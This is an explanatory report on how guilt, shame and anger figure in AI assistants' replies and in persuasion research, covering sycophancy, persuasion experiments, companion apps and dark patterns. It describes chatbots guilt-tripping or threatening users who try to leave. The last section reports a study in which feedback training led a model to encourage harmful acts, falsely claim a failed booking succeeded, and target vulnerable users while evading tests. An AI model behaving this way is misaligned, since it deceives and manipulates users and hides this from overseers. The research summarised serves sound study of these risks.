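The prompt that asked for both removed most of the sycophancy without making the models colder. But Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand to score well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. The users were simulated, and other models wrote the conversation plans to provoke these failures. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing prompts than for estimating how often models flatter real users.

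### Going easy on people who are sorry

A user's remorse can change how a model judges what she did. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 short descriptions of debatable acts from r/AmITheAsshole and added an emotion to each. For example, "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one from a shelter became "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

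Anger and disgust led the models to rate the acts as less acceptable, but remorse generally raised their ratings. For acts on which most people agree, remorse still raised the average rating by 1.79 points for one version of Qwen and 0.76 for the larger Llama model. The newest models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were less sensitive to emotion overall.

Four people rated 100 of the situations, and all four found the acts more acceptable when the person felt remorse, although the paper's abstract says that people don't show the systematic shifts found in the models. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing. The instructions may also have enlarged the effect, because they asked the models to consider how much the added emotion changed the act's acceptability.

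People have good reason to be gentler with someone who is sorry, since she is more likely to make amends and less likely to do the same thing again. Her remorse doesn't undo the harm, though. The mother who was forgotten still spent the afternoon alone, even if her daughter writes that she feels terrible. An assistant can be kind to the daughter because she is sorry, but it shouldn't treat her remorse as evidence that forgetting was fine.

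### When guilt is worth keeping

Guilt over a real harm can push people to put it right, so an assistant that talks a user out of that guilt may leave both the user and the person they hurt worse off. If the woman believes the assistant when it tells her she did nothing wrong, she may not call her mother or apologize. She would then miss the chance to mend things while the hurt is still small, and have less reason to put the next visit in her calendar. Her mother can't object because she isn't part of the conversation. In the experiments in *Science*, the approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

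Those experiments fit this argument but don't prove it, because guilt wasn't one of the main outcomes. Participants may have become less willing to apologise because they changed their minds about who was right, not because they felt less guilty.

More direct evidence comes from *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation* (2022), by Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal. In experiments, people who had done a breathing meditation felt less guilty and were less inclined to make amends for harm they had caused, even though nobody had told them they were in the right. People who meditated on wishing others well were more inclined to make amends than those who focused on their breath. If the same is true of conversations, an assistant would do better to calm the woman by turning her attention to her mother rather than to herself.

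Shame calls for a different approach. A woman who thinks she is a terrible daughter may be too ashamed to call her mother, and the longer she waits, the harder calling becomes. Relieving some of her shame could make the call easier. The meta-analysis described earlier found that shame is correlated with constructive behaviour mainly when people can still repair what they did. This suggests that the most useful comfort is to show her that she can still put things right, although a correlation doesn't prove that this works.

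The idea that gentle wording is enough has less support. In the first of the *Science* experiments, a warm tone made people no more willing than a neutral tone did to repair the relationship. But the participants were imagining someone else's conflict and probably felt little shame, so the result is weak evidence about people who are too ashamed to call.

In the hospital case, the arguments about guilt and shame support much the same reply. The woman feels guilty because she believes, correctly, that she forgot her mother and may have hurt her. If she also feels ashamed, it is because she believes she is a bad daughter, and one missed visit is weak evidence for that. The assistant could say that her mother may have been hurt but that a call tonight would probably help, and then help her write the apology.

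The right reply would change with the facts. If the ward had closed to visitors that day, telling her it wasn't her fault would correct a mistake. If this were the fifth visit she had missed, telling her that anyone can forget once would be false comfort. If her mother had died in the night, she could no longer apologize to her, and there would be much less reason to preserve her guilt. The assistant still shouldn't pretend she had done nothing wrong, but it would have little reason to dwell on the missed visit.

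### Comforting someone for a feeling she doesn't have

All of this assumes that the assistant has guessed her feelings correctly. Suppose it wrongly infers that she is ashamed, and begins by telling her not to be so hard on herself. If she was only in a hurry and wanted a quick message, the reassurance implies that she has something to be ashamed of, which may irritate her or make her wonder whether she ought to feel worse. If she is angry with her brother, who had promised to remind her, it implies that she is the one to blame. If she hasn't thought about her mother's afternoon at all, the assistant excuses her before she has considered what happened.

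Such mistakes would be fairly common. In the CAREBench test described earlier, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed shame to a narrator, it was right 64% of the time. If an assistant with that accuracy comforted 100 users for shame it had inferred, about 36 of them would not have reported feeling any. Some of the 36 might have been hiding their shame, but they might not welcome comfort either, since they had chosen not to mention it. A guess about the woman would probably be even less reliable, because she has written much less about herself than the narrators in that test.

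A wrong guess could also affect the assistant's advice. Saim and Jiang tested only remorse that the person had stated. If models respond the same way to remorse they infer, they will go easier on some users who aren't sorry.

The assistant could ask her how she feels, but someone who wants a two-line message may find the question intrusive. The assistant can often allow for shame without mentioning it. A draft that says "I'm sorry I forgot yesterday, can I come on Thursday?" would suit her if she feels guilty, and it is short enough to send if she is ashamed. It would also work if she is simply busy.

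## How strongly do guilt, shame and anger move people?

Guilt appeals usually persuade people a little, and blunt ones can backfire. The threat of public shame changed people's behaviour in a very large experiment. Angry posts get more attention online, but they may not be more persuasive. Language models can be very persuasive, but in the largest experiments they persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false, and tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model persuades people better when it predicts their emotions more accurately.

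### Guilt appeals

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 experiments with 7,512 participants that compared guilt appeals with neutral messages. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the average person who received a guilt appeal would score higher than about 58% of those who received a neutral message, compared with 50% if the appeals had no effect.

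| Outcome | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Feeling guilty | 0.46 |
| Intending to act | 0.29 |
| Acting | 0.16 |
| Attitude | 0.14 |

The appeals were much better at making people feel guilty than at changing their behavior. The effects also seemed to fade, averaging 0.21 immediately after the message, 0.13 within a week and about zero later, though only one study measured effects after more than a week.

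Appeals about education (0.34) and the environment (0.23) worked best. Appeals in advertising had a slightly negative average effect (−0.11), which would suggest that using guilt to sell flowers may backfire for the shop assistant, but this figure comes from only two studies.

Researchers disagree about how well guilt works in health messages. Peng and colleagues found no effect on average, again from two studies, while *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* pooled eight studies and found a correlation of 0.49, equivalent to more than one standard deviation. Peng and colleagues point out that some of those eight studies changed things other than guilt, such as what readers thought other people were doing. Their own analysis also included outcomes that the other left out.

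An earlier review by Daniel O'Keefe covered a different situation, in which people receive a request just after doing something wrong. It found that they become more willing to agree, with a correlation of 0.28, though Peng and colleagues caution that guilt may not be the reason. This research may be more relevant to chatbots than research on advertisements. Advertisers have to persuade strangers that they have something to feel guilty about, but the woman who forgot to visit her mother has already told the assistant what she did.

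### Why blunt appeals persuade less

O'Keefe also compared explicit guilt appeals with subtler ones in five studies. The explicit appeals aroused more guilt but persuaded people less (r = −0.26). The meta-analysis *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication*, by Turner and Rains, similarly found that more intense appeals made people feel guiltier (r = 0.29), but that how much guilt an appeal aroused didn't predict how well it persuaded.

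The usual explanation is reactance, the resentment people feel when someone tries to limit their freedom to choose. If the shop's assistant tells the woman that her mother spent the afternoon alone, the woman may feel guilty and decide for herself to do something about it. But if it tells her that she abandoned her mother and that flowers are the least she can do, she may object that her brother had promised to remind her, or notice that the shop profits from her guilt. Turner and Rains found that guilt appeals make people angry as well as guilty. People would naturally direct that anger at whoever sent the message.

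Peng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Appeals that blamed the recipient had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for those that only described someone's suffering. Appeals that suggested a way to make amends averaged 0.22, while the three studies without a suggestion averaged −0.20. But the experiments being compared also differed in topic and method. When the researchers adjusted for several other features of the appeals, the estimated effect of blame was still negative, but the confidence interval included zero.

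A system that always sent the message it expected to cause the most guilt would therefore often choose badly. To choose better, it would also have to predict the recipient's resentment and how much they would blame the sender.

### Shame appeals

Fewer studies have tested appeals to shame, and two of the best-known experiments had conflicting results. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) sent letters to Michigan households before a primary election. One letter listed which of the recipients' neighbours had voted in past elections and promised an updated list after this one. It raised turnout to 37.8%, from 29.7% among people who received no letter. A letter that appealed only to civic duty raised turnout to 31.5%.

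The threat of exposure worked even though it was very blunt. People could avoid it by voting, which is quick and which most of them probably thought they should do anyway. The researchers didn't measure shame, so some recipients may have voted out of pride or to avoid gossip. A chatbot in a private conversation usually can't tell a user's neighbours what the user has done.

In *Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages*, Agrawal and Duhachek (2010) found that when people already felt ashamed or guilty, advertisements that played on the same emotion made them defensive. They discounted the risk to themselves and became more inclined to drink. If this holds more widely, a system that correctly detects a user's shame and adds to it may make her stop listening. It might influence her more by offering relief, whether that serves her interests or the company's.

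### Outrage online

Research on anger has mostly measured what people share, like and comment on. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate" or "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets.

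Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) disputed this in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They found that the pattern didn't hold consistently in other collections of tweets, and that the same kind of analysis could make a meaningless feature, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet, look like a cause of retweets. A later meta-analysis by Brady's group found an average increase in sharing of about 13% per word. The association therefore seems real in many datasets, but it is smaller than the first study suggested and doesn't show that the words cause the sharing.

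People can also learn to express more outrage when it gets them attention. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and retweets than usual for outraged tweets later posted more of them. The researchers found the same effect in experiments where they controlled the feedback.

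Ranking algorithms can amplify anger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, showed Twitter users both the tweets the platform's algorithm picked for them and the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent ones. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. A system can therefore learn to show people angry posts because they react to them, even if they would rather see something else.

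Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, looked for the same pattern in about 400,000 YouTube videos posted by South Korean and US news channels in 2024. They trained a model to estimate the probability that a video condemned someone, based on its title and thumbnail. The table compares videos with an estimated probability of 1 to those with a probability of 0, after adjusting for the channel, the video's length and when it was posted.

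| Response | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 4% more | 1.9 times as many |
| Likes | 16% more | 2.3 times as many |
| Comments | 73% more | 3 times as many |

Condemnation was the only emotion linked to more views, likes and comments in both countries. Praise was linked to fewer views and comments, and titles and thumbnails about suffering were linked to fewer likes and comments.

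These are the largest differences the method could produce, since most videos fall between the two extremes. The study also can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the news itself. A corruption scandal would attract many viewers even under a calm headline, and some comments may come from people angry at the channel. The researchers left guilt and shame out of this analysis because their model was too inaccurate at recognising them in English.

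People can watch an angry video and leave a furious comment without changing their opinion. The evidence on outrage is therefore more relevant to a company that wants people's time than to one that wants to change their minds.

### Shaming people into clicking yes

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a data protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. The plan was invented, but participants thought it was real. When given a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% accepted, compared with 25.8% of those shown mild dark patterns and 41.9% of those shown aggressive ones.

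The mild version labelled acceptance as "recommended" and made people go through a second screen to refuse. There, they had to click a button saying that they didn't want to protect their data or credit history. This is confirmshaming, which is wording the refusal option so that choosing it feels shameful. The aggressive version added more screens, including warnings about identity theft that people couldn't immediately skip.

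The mild version combined several tricks, so its results don't isolate the effect of shaming. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tricks separately in a second experiment. Confirmshaming raised acceptance from about 15% to about 20%, so a shaming button seems to work, but less well than putting the price in small print, which raised acceptance to about 30%. A false claim that the offer was about to run out had no detectable effect.

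The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one caused no clear backlash. This matches research on guilt appeals, which finds that people resist pressure more when they notice it. A company that wants to avoid complaints would choose the mild version, even though it would win fewer customers at first.

Buttons show everyone the same words, but a chatbot could base each user's refusal option on what they have said about their family or fears. Experiments on buttons can't measure how much this personalization would add. Some companion apps already use guilt when people try to say goodbye.

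### What makes language models persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question so far. Of the 76,977 people in Britain who took part, most discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly chose the model's strategy and whether it received information about the person.

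| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Picking its replies by predicted effect on opinion, open models | +2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Tailoring to the individual | +0.43 |

The first row compares the factual strategy with telling the model to "be as persuasive as you can", an instruction that moved people by 8.34 points on average. Two strategies based on psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than that instruction. Moral reframing connects the argument to the person's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the person's views before arguing.

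Tailoring added no more than one point under any method the researchers tried. The models received the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and with some methods also details such as age, education and political party, but no estimate of how the person felt.

The system in the second row comes closest to choosing words by anticipating a person's reaction. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies. A version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's opinion most, and the system sent that one. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the ordinary GPT-4o of the time. But the predictor estimated opinions, not emotions. The replies it selected also contained more factual claims, which may be why they worked.

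Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human experts. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers. When the researchers limited a model to short messages at human typing speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had been coached on how it argued. The limit cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

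In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Do emotional appeals beat facts?

Facts seem to work better for changing political opinions, though the evidence is indirect. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders said they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and neither set of experiments told a model to make people feel guilty, ashamed or angry.

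Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did include such appeals in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They had Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people in Britain, the United States and India on public policy, investments or health supplements. A third of the 10,101 participants only read a set of cards arguing for one side. Another third talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to a version that the researchers also told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear.

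The researchers counted these techniques only in the policy conversations, where they appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. On policy, both versions persuaded people better than the cards did on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In the other two areas, the version told to manipulate did better than the other version on only some measures of belief.

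Appeals to guilt or fear were linked to less change in belief and behaviour. This could be reactance again, or the model may have used guilt in response to people who were already resisting. Attacks on other people or groups were linked to more change in belief. These attacks encourage anger at somebody else, so they may cause less resentment towards the speaker. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some could be due to chance.

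Emotional wording can also do harm without making an argument much more convincing. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), language models rewrote faulty arguments to be more emotional. Readers found the new versions only slightly more convincing, but were 5.5% less accurate at noticing that the reasoning was flawed. They often didn't perceive the intended emotion.

Most of these results concern opinions, and companies usually care more about what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. The success of facts in political arguments may therefore not carry over to purchases or subscriptions.

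A donation experiment in the study with human experts provides some evidence that facts can persuade people to give. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve. But participants also rated Claude higher than the fundraisers on stirring their emotions and on making them expect to regret not giving. The experiment can't show whether the facts or the feelings increased donations, and the facts may have worked by causing the feelings. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

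### The missing experiment

The strongest form of the worry is that a model will accurately predict a person's moral emotions and use the prediction to choose words that persuade her more effectively. There is evidence that models can estimate feelings fairly well and that they can persuade. But no experiment appears to have varied how accurately a model predicts emotions and measured whether its persuasiveness changed.

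The closest test is *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), in which Moore, Cooper and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 try to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. o3 could see what the target already knew and valued in half the games, and had to find out by asking in the rest. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Target | Shown the target's mind | Had to ask |
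|---|---|---|
| A program that responded only to relevant facts | 65% | 6% |
| People playing an assigned role | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own preferences | 94% | 43% |

Against the program, o3 did far better when it had information about the target's mind, while human persuaders did about equally well either way, succeeding in 22% of games with the information and 29% without it. Against people, o3 often succeeded without the information. It asked few questions and disclosed many facts, much like the models in the political experiments.

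The last row does not settle the question, even though o3's success rate more than doubled when it knew what people wanted. The result rests on only 41 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues included games they had originally excluded. They also gave o3 either complete information or none, whereas a real system would work from guesses about feelings, many of them wrong.

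The other evidence suggests that the gain from better emotional predictions might be small. Tailoring added less than half a point in the largest experiments, and making people feel guiltier doesn't reliably make them easier to persuade. But those experiments tailored political arguments using facts such as age and party. A florist could gain much more from knowing that a user feels guilty about her mother than a political campaign gains from knowing her age.

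A direct test would have all participants talk to the same model but vary the information it is given about their feelings. For some participants, this would be their own report of how they felt. For others, it would be a typical observer's guess or a deliberately wrong guess. The researchers would then compare what the participants in each group bought, signed or believed.

Such a test might need to be very large. Suppose people's final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure). Researchers would need about 34,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points, the size of the tailoring effect. They would need about 1,200 per group to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 2.3 points, roughly the effect of telling a model to use facts.

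## Do products already use these feelings to hold users or sell to them?

Several popular companion apps, which sell chatbots as friends or partners, answer a goodbye with lines that could make the user feel guilty about leaving. In an experiment, such a line kept people chatting slightly longer, but a line that made them curious worked much better and put them off the app less. There is far less evidence that companies predict when an individual user will feel guilty or ashamed and use that moment to sell them something.

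### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

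| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The first five apps gave 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, or 37.4%. With Flourish included, the share would be 31%. The paper's abstract and some press coverage give 43%, but that figure doesn't match the counts for the individual apps and is probably left over from an earlier draft. Harvard's own news story, *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), uses the 37.4% figure.

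The differences between apps are hard to explain. Advertising doesn't account for them, since Chai carried ads and Replika didn't, yet Replika's replies were manipulative more than twice as often as Chai's. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of the difference may come from the characters rather than the company's own design. Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. It is run by a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit, but one app isn't enough to establish that its purpose or legal form is the reason.

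De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, at 34%, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Some of these replies are no worse than what a friend might say at the end of an evening. The clearest guilt appeals, which the researchers called emotional neglect, implied that the user was hurting the chatbot by abandoning it. They made up 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

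The other tactics were pressing the user for an answer (20%), hinting at something she would miss (16%), describing the chatbot as physically holding her back (13%) and carrying on as if she hadn't said goodbye (3%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

### Guilt, curiosity and anger

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work in three experiments with about 3,450 American adults in total (the abstract says 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or a scripted line based on one of five tactics. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

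In the last experiment, 1,137 other people imagined using a companion app and read a short exchange that ended with one of the lines. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would want to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments.

| Tactic | Part of the scripted reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
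| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The 14-fold increase in engagement that news reports often attribute to manipulative goodbyes comes only from the fear-of-missing-out line. People sent almost nothing after a neutral farewell, so the actual gain was about three messages and 80 seconds. Jessie had also promised to say one more thing, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to reply.

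People sent about four times as many messages after the guilt line as after the neutral farewell, but this amounted to 26 extra seconds and less than one extra message per person.

Participants also rated how guilty, angry and curious they felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out line kept people chatting. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages under all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any effect. So a line that looks designed to cause guilt may keep people talking for other reasons.

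One of those reasons seems to be politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, people repeated that they were leaving. Of those who answered the guilt line, 54% were polite and 21% pushed back, including one who told Jessie "you're going to stop existing lol". Some of the polite replies may have come from mild guilt that people didn't want to admit feeling towards software, but the ratings don't show it.

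The result may not hold for people who have used a companion for a long time. Guilt is strongest in close relationships, and these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. In the second experiment, the fear-of-missing-out line worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. But that experiment didn't include the guilt line, and a ten-minute difference is small compared with a year of nightly conversations.

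Everyone assigned to a tactic received the same sentence, whatever they had said to Jessie, so these experiments can't show how much predicting an individual user's feelings would add. A companion that remembered a user's guilt about neglecting her mother might write a line that is much more effective or much more offensive.

### What guilt costs the company

The guilt line raised people's wish to stop using the app from 46 to 70 points, and their intention to criticise it to others from 35 to 62. It also made them more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The fear-of-missing-out line had no detectable effect on any of these measures. Participants were stating intentions about an imagined app, so real users might not cancel as readily, especially if they were fond of their companion.

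In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are bad at noticing manipulation that works through fear of missing out. His own data suggest they are a little better at it than that, since participants rated the fear-of-missing-out line as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but it still didn't put them off the app. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave, adds that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

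In the audit, the apps implied emotional neglect more often than they hinted at something the user would miss (79 replies versus 58), although a company that ran these experiments on its own users would probably drop the guilt message and keep the curiosity message. Guilt may work better on attached users than on strangers, or these companies may never have compared the two messages.

Curiosity lines have spread beyond companion apps. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) reproduces a ChatGPT reply that ends by offering to reveal something if the user wants to hear it. The offer can be useful, and a user who isn't trying to leave may welcome it.

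### Where guilt fits among other tactics

In their report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, Joshi and colleagues reviewed research on dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices that serve the company. They identified 37 that could apply to chatbots and sorted them into five groups, covering personal data, misleading information, engagement, false emotional connection and money. Guilt appeals and confirmshaming are in the false emotional connection group, along with flattery and pretended feelings.

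The list is useful for recognising tactics, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Some of the 37 tactics are hypothetical. For example, an app could threaten to erase a companion's memories unless the user pays, but Joshi and colleagues say nobody has yet observed a chatbot doing this.

Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), focus on designs that exploit people's wish to build and look after relationships. They describe seven, and at least three of them involve moral emotions:

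- **Soliciting care** can cause guilt. One user's companion would suddenly beg not to be abandoned. The user sometimes had the app generate a different reply, but then felt bad for having erased what the companion had said.
- **Baiting** can cause anger. Some companions accuse users of not really loving them, and users argue back. One complained that arguments quickly used up the free messages, after which the app asked for money.
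- **Excessive validation** can relieve shame that might have been useful. A woman told her companion that she gives up easily, and it replied that giving up is a way of taking responsibility for oneself. She came to see the habit as a strength.

Some of these examples seem to come from the interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Six had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. When one student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he then asked what was worrying it.

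In the most extreme case, a companion on Character.AI became possessive and threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave it. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. Another user had modelled the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the company probably didn't write or intend the threat, although it ran the service that delivered it.

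Sixteen volunteers, some of them found through their public posts about these relationships, can't show how often any of this happens. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), another audit, gives a better idea of how guilt compares with other ways of making money. The researchers signed up for five companion apps, bought and cancelled subscriptions, and recorded every dark pattern they noticed, 276 in all. Many were familiar from other kinds of apps, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X", or prices that appear only after the user has tried a feature.

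Rauh and colleagues also told each app's character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said that it valued their friendship. This agrees with what De Freitas and colleagues found, but Rauh and colleagues tested only one message per app.

### Selling to people at a low moment

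None of these audits found anything like the shop assistant in the earlier example, which sells a woman flowers by using her guilt about her mother. Joshi and colleagues include "targeting users when vulnerable", such as showing an ad to someone who is upset, among their 37 patterns, but they say there is no evidence yet that chatbot companies do this.

The emotional selling that researchers have observed in companion apps is cruder and relies more on affection than on guilt. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and that the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it. Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint alleging that Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could open.

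The best-known case of a company linking advertising to low moods involves Facebook. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told an advertiser it could estimate when teenagers had feelings such as insecurity or worthlessness. Feeling worthless is close to shame. Facebook replied that it had never used the analysis to target ads, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. It also admitted that the research hadn't gone through its usual review.

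Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and passed this on to advertisers. In one of her examples, a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an ad for a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony false.

The document is therefore evidence that Facebook analysed teenagers' moods and told an advertiser it could do so. The claim that the company used this ability to choose which ads individual teenagers saw remains unproven. Nobody has published figures on whether such targeting makes ads more effective.

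A chatbot company could learn much more about its users' feelings than Facebook could from posts and photos, because people tell chatbots what they regret. Advertising now gives some companies a reason to use that knowledge. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads. It excluded some topics, including health, religion and sexual orientation, but not guilt, although a conversation about a mother in hospital might count as health. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that free versions of ChatGPT would carry ads, it said it would not share conversations with advertisers or show ads near topics such as mental health.

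The companies set these rules themselves, and outsiders can't easily check whether the companies follow them. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a user who gets a product recommendation from a chatbot usually can't tell whether it comes from her past conversations, ordinary search results or a commercial deal. A recommendation based on a prediction that she will feel guilty would look the same to her.

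### Written by designers or learned in training

A chatbot might plead with users not to leave for several reasons. A designer might write the plea into a character's instructions. The model might imitate the many stories and messages where lovers beg each other to stay. Or a company might train the model on a measure such as time spent in the app, and the model might learn to plead because pleading raises its score. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applied to the replies they collected. Joshi and colleagues argue that companies still bear some responsibility for tactics that nobody planned, because the large differences between apps suggest that design choices matter.

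The best evidence that training can produce such behaviour comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They tested what a model would learn if a company trained it on users' approval, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's replies. They used Llama-3-8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Language models played the users and approved or disapproved of its replies, and the researchers retrained it on this feedback after each round of conversations.

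The model started to behave badly within a few rounds. In one setting, users told it that they very much wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage these users and stop mentioning the dangers. In another, it tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

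Williams and colleagues then changed the experiment so that most users who wanted to do something harmful disapproved of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that tested the model on typical users could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did.

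The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety training into the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although the model did better on safety tests. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

This is an early result from a small model, and the simulation made vulnerable users easy to find because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom reveal this so plainly, but a real companion app may have months of conversations it can use to work out who is vulnerable.

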